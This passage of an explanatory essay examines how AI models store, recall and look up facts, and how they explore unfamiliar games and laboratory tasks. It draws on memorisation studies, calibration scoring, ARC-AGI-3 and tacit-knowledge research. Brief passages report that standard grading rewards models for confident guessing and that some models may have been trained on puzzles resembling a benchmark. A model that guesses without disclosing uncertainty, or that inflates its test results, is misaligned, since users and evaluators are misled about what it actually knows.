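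Room does become scarce if a model has to store everything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise individual items until their capacity is full, then memorise less and begin to generalise. This helps when the data follow a pattern, but a full model would probably lose an isolated measurement that fits no pattern.

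### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases for 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess and stable over time. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question in that context. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight attempts at either task were right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two for the item that comes second in the original text and two for the item that comes first. A model had to do well on all four to pass the recall test.

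The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without intermediate reasoning and 11–12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues think this suggests that the reasoning text helps a model retrieve what is already in its weights, since the questions need no chain of deduction.

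The models stored and recalled rare facts least reliably. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Rephrasing a question made no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with invented biographies, because Wikipedia's content circulates in many versions on the web and the models were probably trained on more than one wording of these facts.

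Scores on some tests of recall without tools look low because the designers pick hard questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score when the test launched, 55.6 out of 100, though newer models may do better. The score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with its accuracy on those it attempts. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that the original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and that the selection also favoured questions that some later models found hard. A score of 55.6 therefore does not mean that a model has lost almost half of what it read. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar set of 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, selected because several open models got them wrong.

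A model's score also depends on how willing it is to answer, because Epoch AI counts only correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI therefore began telling every model that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and retired its earlier scores.

### Asking for a fact in reverse

A physiology text might state that the squid has a nerve fibre up to a millimetre across. Hodgkin and Huxley faced the reverse question of which animal has a nerve fibre thick enough to take an electrode. A person who has learned the statement can answer that question almost as easily as one about the squid's nerve fibre. A language model's ability to answer can depend heavily on whether the question follows the order of the statement.

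Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed the film, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). Next-word training explains this well, because the sentence trains the network to produce the film after the name but not the name after the film.

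Training on more ordinary text does not fully solve the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that a few facts recur constantly while most are rare, so even trillions of words leave many facts stated in only one order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that changing the training data can overcome the failure without a new kind of network.

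It is less clear what models learn from such remedies. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models answered reversed questions well only if training had explicitly made them predict the item that normally comes first. The models' internal states looked as if they held two separate entries, one for each direction, and there was little evidence of a single fact usable in both.

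In ordinary use the failure is now milder than in the 2023 experiment. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the nine-point gap to two. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it. The multiple-choice result does not establish this, because a model given "squid" as an option can check it in the familiar direction, from the animal to the fibre. A model that relies on this check still needs someone to supply "squid" as an option.

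### Old values and new ones

When a fact changes, documents with the old version stay in the training data. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) divides wrong answers about such facts into stale recall, where the answer used to be true, and confabulation, where it was never true. A Llama 2 model showed stale recall when it was asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 and named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach.

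A model may give an outdated answer even though its weights also contain the current one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a role such as head of state, chief executive or coach, and tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. To exclude cases where a model did not know the newer name, they kept only those in which it gave that name a reasonable probability when the question mentioned a date. In 4–10% of these, the model favoured the newer name when the question included the date but the older name when it did not. Adding a short prefix with the date recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts. Copying the network's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the answer in 72–85% of them.

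A similar problem occurs in medicine, a field closer to research. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) draws 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers changed as new evidence came in. All eight models tested had memorised some of the outdated findings, and the study traced outdated knowledge to the training data. In contrast, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on superseded clinical guidelines was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current ones.

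Hossain and colleagues suspect that older facts have an advantage because they have had more time to accumulate in print, though they did not test this by following one model through its training. If they are right, a change to CODATA's recommended value for the gravitational constant would be hard for a model to learn. The training data for a model trained a year after the change would contain the new number in a handful of papers and the old one in years of textbooks.

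### Would larger models or search solve this?

Larger models remember more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The link between size and stored facts is close enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses it to estimate the undisclosed size of commercial models from what they can recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages, so storage rates measured in small experimental models may not apply to the largest ones.

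Increasing a model's size helps it store facts more than it helps it retrieve them. As the Gemma models grew, their errors shifted from facts they had not stored to facts they had stored but could not recall. General ability is also not a good guide to stored knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the older Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast on an index that combines recall with avoidance of false answers, although those two models were more capable overall. A larger model is no better at supplying facts that were missing from its training data.

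A search tool removes much of the remaining difficulty. If an agent needs a melting point, it should look it up, even if it could probably recall it. Relying on search means accepting the weak reading of Gillen and Barnett's claim. Recall still matters for deciding what to search for. A physiologist who had never heard of the squid's giant fibre could have searched for "large nerve fibres", but only after seeing that the fibres' small size was the obstacle and that another animal might have larger ones. In research the useful fact often comes from a field where nobody was looking, and an agent with poor recall would have to run many more searches to find it. Calderon and colleagues make the related point that knowledge in the weights helps a model work quickly and combine information across contexts.

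### Specialised scientific facts

Specialised results tend to combine the conditions that make storage and recall unreliable. A paper may give a compound's binding strength once, in a table, next to the compound's name. Few other papers repeat it, hardly anyone states it in the opposite order, and a later paper may correct it. Researchers' questions also focus on such facts far more than ordinary text does. This violates an assumption behind the bound of Kalai and colleagues, who expect even higher error rates when that assumption fails.

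However, scientific facts are rarely as arbitrary as birthdays. Chemically similar compounds often have similar melting points, so a model can give a roughly correct value for a compound that wasn't in its training data. To give the exact value, it must have memorized it. This makes errors smaller but harder to spot, since a wrong value of 163 °C looks as plausible as the correct 157 °C.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. About 160 of the questions in SimpleQA Verified (16%) cover science and technology, and Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, which they describe as relatively prominent. The medical tests are closer to specialist work, but they draw on reviews and guidelines, which summarise many papers. Models are likely to recall a result less reliably if it appears only in its original paper.

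To help models hold rare but important facts, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to reword the texts that contain them before pretraining, since waiting until fine-tuning is often too late. This would make sense for a reference work on drug interactions. It is harder for a research project, because developers would have to know before training which obscure results will matter. In 1935, a year before Young told physiologists about the squid, few people studying nerve conduction would have singled out squid anatomy as important.

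## How can an AI system notice what it does not know and find it out?

Developers cannot foresee which obscure results a project will need, so a research system has to find many of them while it works. It has to notice that it is missing something, choose a way to find it, judge the answer and record it. A system can be good at three of these steps and still fail at the fourth.

### From a gap to a usable record

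Suppose an agent has to melt a rare compound in a laboratory furnace. It needs the compound's melting point, the furnace's maximum safe heating rate and the moisture content of today's sample. If the agent lists these quantities before it starts, it can check which ones it does not know. If it writes the whole procedure without first making this list, it may fill in a plausible heating rate without marking it as a guess.

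The best source depends on the kind of fact. Recall takes almost no time or computation, but models recall rare facts least reliably. A search should find the melting point if somebody has published it. The heating rate may be in a manual, or only the technician who runs the furnace may know it, in which case the agent has to ask. Nobody has a record of this morning's moisture, so the agent must measure it. The agent can calculate an answer that follows from known facts, such as the energy needed to heat a given mass of the compound.

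The agent then has to judge what it has found. A search for NIST's new value of the gravitational constant can return two different numbers for the same experiment. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are independent, since ten websites that copied one handbook count as one source. An agent can also be too sceptical, as Bernstein was about the overshoot in the nerve impulse.

A useful record includes the number, its unit, the uncertainty, the source and the conditions. "Moisture 3%" is of little use tomorrow if the agent did not note when it took the reading. If the agent records nothing, it will have to find the answer again in its next session.

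### When is it worth reading the manual?

Finding things out takes time and money, so an agent also has to decide when it already knows enough. Suppose a wrong setting on a machine costs $100, while reading the manual costs $2 and always gives the right setting. A system that is right about such settings 70% of the time loses an average of 0.3 × $100 = $30 if it guesses, so it should read the manual. But if it overestimates its accuracy at 99%, it expects to lose only $1 by guessing and skips the manual. If p is the probability that the guess is right, reading the manual is worthwhile when 100(1 − p) > 2, or when p is below 98%.

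The table compares three systems that all know the right setting for 70% of machines and differ only in how well they judge their own knowledge. The overconfident system loses 28 units more per machine than it would have lost by reading the manual.

| How sure the system is | What it does | Average cost per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 99% sure about every machine | Never reads | 30 |
| 70% sure about every machine | Always reads | 2 |
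| Certain of the settings it knows, aware that it lacks the others | Reads for 30% of machines | 0.6 |

The second and third systems are both well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The third does better because it also assigns higher confidence to its good answers than to its bad ones. Calibration prevents the largest loss, but it is not enough on its own to make a system efficient.

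The 98% threshold depends on how accurate the manual is and how many machines need the setting. If the manual is for a slightly different version of the machine and gives a wrong setting 5% of the time, the average loss from reading it is 2 + 5 = 7 units, and the system should read only when it is less than 93% sure. If 50 identical machines need the same setting, the loss from a wrong guess is 5,000 units, while the loss from reading is still 2, provided the system records the answer. Even a system that is rightly 99% sure should then read.

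### Gaps that a system does not suspect

An agent that knows it lacks the heating rate can ask for it. But it may not know that the furnace has a manual, or that this particular furnace overheats in damp weather. If it doesn't, it won't think to ask about the weather, and it can't judge whether the manual is worth the time to read.

An agent can benefit from routinely looking for documentation before it uses an unfamiliar machine, even when it doesn't suspect a specific problem. Suppose it is 90% sure of a setting and has no idea whether a manual exists, so it puts the chance at one half. Searching for a manual adds 1 unit of loss, reading it adds 2, and guessing the setting adds 10 on average. If the agent searches, and guesses only when it finds nothing, its average loss is 1 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10) = 7 units, compared with 10 for guessing straight away.

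An agent can find other gaps in its knowledge when its predictions fail. If it expects the furnace to reach 200 °C after ten minutes and the thermometer reads 170 °C, one of its assumptions must be wrong, though it does not yet know which. Without the prediction, it would have no reason to find 170 °C odd. Kumar found the apparent offset in NIST's gravity balance similarly, by comparing two sets of forces that should have agreed. A mistaken assumption that happens to produce the expected result is much harder to catch.

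### Calibration and the reward for guessing

Developers can partly measure whether a model recognises the gaps it can name by asking it factual questions and letting it decline to answer, which is called abstention. The test AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining doesn't change it. A model that gets 50% right and 50% wrong scores 0, while one that gets 40% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest scores 30, despite fewer correct answers. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Most of the models tested therefore gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. These results are about a year old and do not describe the newest models.

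Kalai and colleagues, who proved the bound on errors from facts that appear only once, blame ordinary grading for much of this behaviour. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model that is only 10% sure therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance, and that was partial. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

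They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

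The right threshold varies with the decision. In the manual example, the system should rely on its guess only when it is more than 98% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 49 points. A model trained to do well on AA-Omniscience would learn to answer when it is 60% sure, but at that confidence it should still look up the setting. It needs a usable estimate of its own confidence and some idea of how bad a mistake would be. Scores on exam questions don't measure whether it can judge how bad a mistake would be.

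### Games without instructions

An agent that declines to answer has dealt only with the first step, noticing what it does not know. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 small computer games that test whether an agent can go on to find the answer by acting. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying things and then use what it has learned on a series of harder levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. They published 25 of the games and keep the rest private, using 55 of the private ones to test commercial models.

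Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

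The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If a typical successful human needed h actions for a level and the AI system needed a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A system that finished only the first level of every such game, in as many actions as the human, would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

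The best score at the launch in March 2026 was far lower, at 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation was then comparing systems with the second-best of the ten human players. In the April revision of its paper, it used a player nearer the middle of those who finished, which raised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Even by this easier standard, models rarely completed an introductory level efficiently.

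Scores then rose quickly. A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each new picture and carries text from one move to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the foundation's standard harness in July 2026. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for the model of that name. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

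### How the earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a written solution, and a person then checked the findings.

Most often, the models saw what an action did but did not work out what it was for. One game requires the player to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had found which key turned the bucket and which applied the paint, but it never combined them into a plan.

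The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. A model that mistakes a new game for a familiar one does not notice that it has not learned the rules, so it does not investigate them.

A third failure occurs when a mistaken assumption happens to work at first. In a game with two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, but Opus 4.7 kept to its theory and never recovered.

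Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then drop it. In a game of mirrored movements, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. An agent has to keep several explanations open at first, but also choose actions that will rule some of them out.

### The same model with a better memory

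Some of GPT-5.5's difficulties may have come from the harness. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning from earlier moves and summarised old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

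This also explains how GPT-6 Astra could score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games in results published the same day. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes. A second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two scores used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is nearly as large with both harnesses at the maximum setting, where Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

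Which score is fairer depends on the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, rejects harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The higher score is the more natural comparison with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower score is informative about the last of the four steps, because it depends on how well the model chooses what to write down. A research agent that works for weeks may need both to remember its earlier thinking and to choose well what to write down, since even a good summary drops details and the agent's developers may restart it.

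On the standard harness, Astra wrote unusually compact notes, inventing a shorthand for object positions, inferred rules and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened next. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

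Other developers have since reported similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. These scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* confirms that scores may come from either harness. The list evidently uses the Provider Adapter for at least GPT-6, since it gives that model 99.95%.

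### Did the models learn to explore, or learn this kind of game?

Developers knew the format of the games by the time they built the later models, so they could have trained those models on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing any of the private ones. The foundation believes that this happened with its two older tests, whether by design or by accident. As evidence, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* cites Gemini 3's reasoning on one of those tests, in which the model used the test's code numbers for colours although nobody had given it those numbers.

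The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of a similar type, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. The comparison covers only Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much of Astra's later gain came from such training.

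It is also uncertain whether the low early scores reflected an inability to explore. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering hidden rules in text games, imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text and did not find the efficiency advantage that humans have on the original set. This suggests that part of the original difficulty came from perception and spatial reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a specially built harness. But it scored 0% on another game with the same harness, so one success does not rule out trouble with perception elsewhere. The text versions are weak evidence too, since there were only five and some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that text cannot reproduce.

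### Finding altered laws of physics

Scientific experiments usually aim to find a quantitative law, which ARC-AGI-3 never requires of a player. *NewtonBench* (2025), by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, comes closer. It changes the mathematical form of familiar laws from 12 areas of physics, so that a model which recites the textbook version gets the answer wrong. The agent chooses the inputs of a simulated experiment, receives the results and then submits a formula. It can test the law directly in the easier of the 324 tasks, but in the harder ones the law is one part of a larger simulated system, and the agent has to infer it from quantities that also depend on the other parts.

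In an imaginary world where gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, an agent that doubles the distance between two masses would find that the force falls to 35% of its earlier value, whereas Newton's law predicts 25%. If the readings are exact, one comparison is enough to detect the difference. If each reading has a random error of 1%, the agent's estimate of the exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to rule out Newton's law but too large to distinguish 1.50 from 1.51. Increasing the distance tenfold instead of doubling it would reduce the standard error to about 0.006, if the instrument measures the weaker force with the same percentage error. Choosing a better experiment can therefore improve an estimate as much as repeating a poor one several times.

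Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025. The best could often discover simple laws, but their success rate dropped sharply in more complicated systems, and even small random errors in the readings lowered it. Some of the more capable models did worse when given a tool for running code, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to agents that stopped exploring too early and fitted a formula to the data they already had. These agents failed to notice what they still did not know, since a formula can fit ten readings well and be wrong outside their range. The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 since then are a reason to expect better results from current models, but they do not show how well those models handle noisy measurements, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have none.

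### From a game to a laboratory

ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. In these games, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful trial can establish a rule. Laboratory readings vary, and an instrument may be wrong by the same amount every time. The player also learns when a level is complete, while a physicist gets no comparable signal that a theory is correct.

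A player of ARC-AGI-3 also has a narrower range of possible gaps in its knowledge than a scientist in a laboratory. Every player knows from the start that it does not know the rules, and it can try only a handful of keys and clicks. There is no manual to find outside the game and no technician who knows about a fault. Mechanics that first appear on later levels can still surprise a player, as happened with Opus 4.7's false theory of the click. But the surprise comes within minutes and the player can reset the level, whereas a chemist who misunderstands a furnace may lose a sample that took months to make.

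Physical action adds a difficulty that scores on games do not measure. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test from November 2026 in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before the rooms and lighting changed. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, scored 46.1 out of 100. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first with 71.0. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without error, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials with a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main obstacle was grasping. In a further experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though the researchers had told them it was fragile.

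Better control software may solve some of these problems. Laurente-Ticong also describes a separate experiment with real robotic arms, in which the company Robocurve let one of OpenAI's Astra models adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once. The arms then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

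## How do new skills and methods differ from new facts?

The language models that broke dishes in the robot experiment had the information that the dishes were fragile but lacked the skill to handle them safely.

A fact can be stated in a sentence, and one question can test whether someone knows it. A skill has to work on cases that are new to the person using it. A student who recites the rule for long division shows that she knows a fact about division, but to show the skill she has to divide numbers she hasn't seen before.

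The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew this distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), calling the two kinds of knowledge "knowing that" and "knowing how". He argued that if skilled action always required consulting a rule first, applying that rule well would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to do some things without consulting a rule. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that a person who knows how to swim does know a fact, that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. But they added that she must know it in a practical form, which a spectator could lack. On either view, written instructions help only a reader who can already carry out the individual steps.

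### Why training leaves some skills out

Gillen and Barnett argue that training will not build a skill into a model's weights if the skill would not have helped with any of the training examples. A model trained without any French or differential calculus would have to learn them afterward. They give Monte Carlo methods as an example of a skill that somebody first had to invent.

French and calculus would be missing for different reasons. Much of French is convention. Nobody could infer from a library of Chinese physics books that French speakers call a dog *chien*, so the model would lack thousands of facts, and somebody would have to supply French text or speech. Calculus follows from older mathematics, and a good enough reasoner could work it out, as Newton and Leibniz did, so the claim about calculus is a judgement about difficulty. Gillen and Barnett doubt that an AI system could "intuit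 or extrapolate to" calculus, but they accept that it could learn calculus through explicit work.

Training produces abilities that no single example required. Predicting highly varied text rewards a general ability to continue patterns, which is why a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a few examples in its context window. If a skill is close to others that training built, its absence from the training data does not prove that the model lacks it.

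### The Monte Carlo method

Suppose a physicist wants the average of a quantity that depends on 10 variables. She could try 10 values of each variable in every combination, but this grid has 10¹⁰ (10 billion) points. A computer that evaluates a million points per second would need almost three hours. With 20 variables, it would need about three million years.

The Monte Carlo method replaces the grid with a random sample. The physicist picks N points at random, evaluates the quantity at each one and takes the average. If σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over all possible points, the standard error of the average follows the same formula as for repeated measurements:

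σ/√N.

This formula does not include the number of variables. With 10,000 points, the standard error is 1% of σ whether there are ten variables or a hundred, although σ may be larger with a hundred.

For a smooth quantity, the error of a simple grid shrinks with the square of the spacing between points. With N points in d dimensions, the spacing is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the error is proportional to N^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, one more correct digit takes 100,000 times as many grid points but only 100 times as many random points. The two methods improve at the same rate in four dimensions, and the grid improves faster in fewer.

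Nuclear physicists used the method to follow neutrons. A neutron in a piece of uranium travels some distance and hits a nucleus, which may deflect it, absorb it or split. The physicists simulated each event with a random draw based on the known probabilities. If 3,000 of 10,000 simulated neutrons escape, the estimated chance of escape is 30%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

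Gillen and Barnett write that scientists invented these methods during the Manhattan Project and that they "simply did not exist" before it. The usual history dates them slightly later. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Roger Eckhardt, 1987) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that the idea came to him in 1946, while playing solitaire during an illness. He tried to calculate the chance of winning a game, then wondered whether it would be easier to play a hundred games and count the wins. Ulam discussed the idea with John von Neumann, who wrote out a plan for neutron calculations in March 1947, and the early computer ENIAC ran the first ones in 1948. Ulam's idea could generously be counted as part of the project, since the US Army still controlled the Los Alamos laboratory in 1946, but the bombs had already been built.

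The bomb project therefore did not depend on this method, but it is still a good example of one that researchers developed during new work because their existing methods were too slow. Ulam and von Neumann took an old statistical idea and used a new machine to make it practical. Nicholas Metropolis, who worked on the first calculations, reports in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987) that Enrico Fermi had used random sampling by hand to study neutrons in Rome in the 1930s.

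### What written accounts leave out

Anyone with some programming experience can learn the basic Monte Carlo method from a page of text, but laboratory methods are often harder to pass on. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, follows British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. None built a working laser from published articles alone, and talking to someone who knew about the laser but had not built one was not enough. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

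One missing detail was that the wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short. The builders did not know this at first. Some met the requirement anyway by copying an awkward layout that placed the capacitor close to the electrode, while others moved the capacitor somewhere more convenient and built lasers that did not work. Part of what looked like an inexpressible skill was a fact that nobody had noticed, and once someone recognised it, they could state it in one sentence.

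Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), concerns a measurement that Western physicists took about 20 years to reproduce. A group in Moscow had found that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time, which made them attractive for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost in one cycle. A crystal with a Q of 100 million loses about 6 parts in 100 million of its energy per cycle, so slight friction with the thread it hangs from can spoil the measurement.

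Physicists in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after they and the Russian group had visited each other. A Russian visitor showed them how to choose the thread and how to grease it, sometimes by drawing it across his nose. The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to trust the Russian result and keep trying. Collins suggested that experimenters report how difficult an experiment was, so that readers would not take early failures as evidence against the result. An AI system that had read only reports of successful experiments would need the same warning.

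Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without writing it down in full. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote a scientist, interviewed by Collins, who said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". They think that people could write down some tacit knowledge, such as the reason for a design choice, and film some of the rest. But they expect that robots will have to practise in the laboratory, as doctoral students do, because watching a procedure is not the same as doing it. They note that scholars still disagree about whether some tacit knowledge can never be put into words.

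### What hands-on researchers report

In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers who do physical work in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience and primate behaviour. Many doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge. A field roboticist could not get useful help with a faulty robot from ChatGPT because she could not put the robot's movements into words. A primate researcher could tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight, and said image-recognition software was still far from good enough for his data. People who make fuel capsules for fusion experiments judge partly by touch whether a capsule is right.

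The interviews record what researchers believe about AI and did not test any system. Most participants were early in their careers, all worked in the United States or Western Europe, and they were probably more open to AI than average. Some of the knowledge they described is easier to write down than they implied. One biochemist said that AI could not plan a whole experiment because it does not know how her work moves between rooms, but she then listed the rooms in order, which is a local fact she could put in a file.

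The same researchers found AI useful when they could put the problem into words. The primate researcher asked ChatGPT which tool and blade to use for cutting acrylic, and a psychologist used it to diagnose a graphics card fault that had nearly made her cancel a day of experiments.

A model can learn a tacit skill if the skill leaves enough traces in its training data. Few French speakers can state all the rules of French grammar, but a language model learns to follow them because every French sentence is a product of grammatical skill. A network could also learn to recognise chimpanzees from enough labelled photographs, even if nobody can explain how to tell them apart. Hou and colleagues' argument that unwritten knowledge by definition cannot be in a language model's training text is therefore too strong as a general rule. It does hold for the feel of a capsule, and for a greased thread,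 which leaves no trace in a published value of Q.

Advice from an AI system may also fail to give people a skill. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, four people succeeded with AI help and five without it, too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better help. The trial also tested people working with advice, so it is weak evidence of how well an AI system would do with its own instruments.

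### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can test Gillen and Barnett's claim about missing skills by training a model only on text from before a skill existed. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge is not a reliable substitute, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

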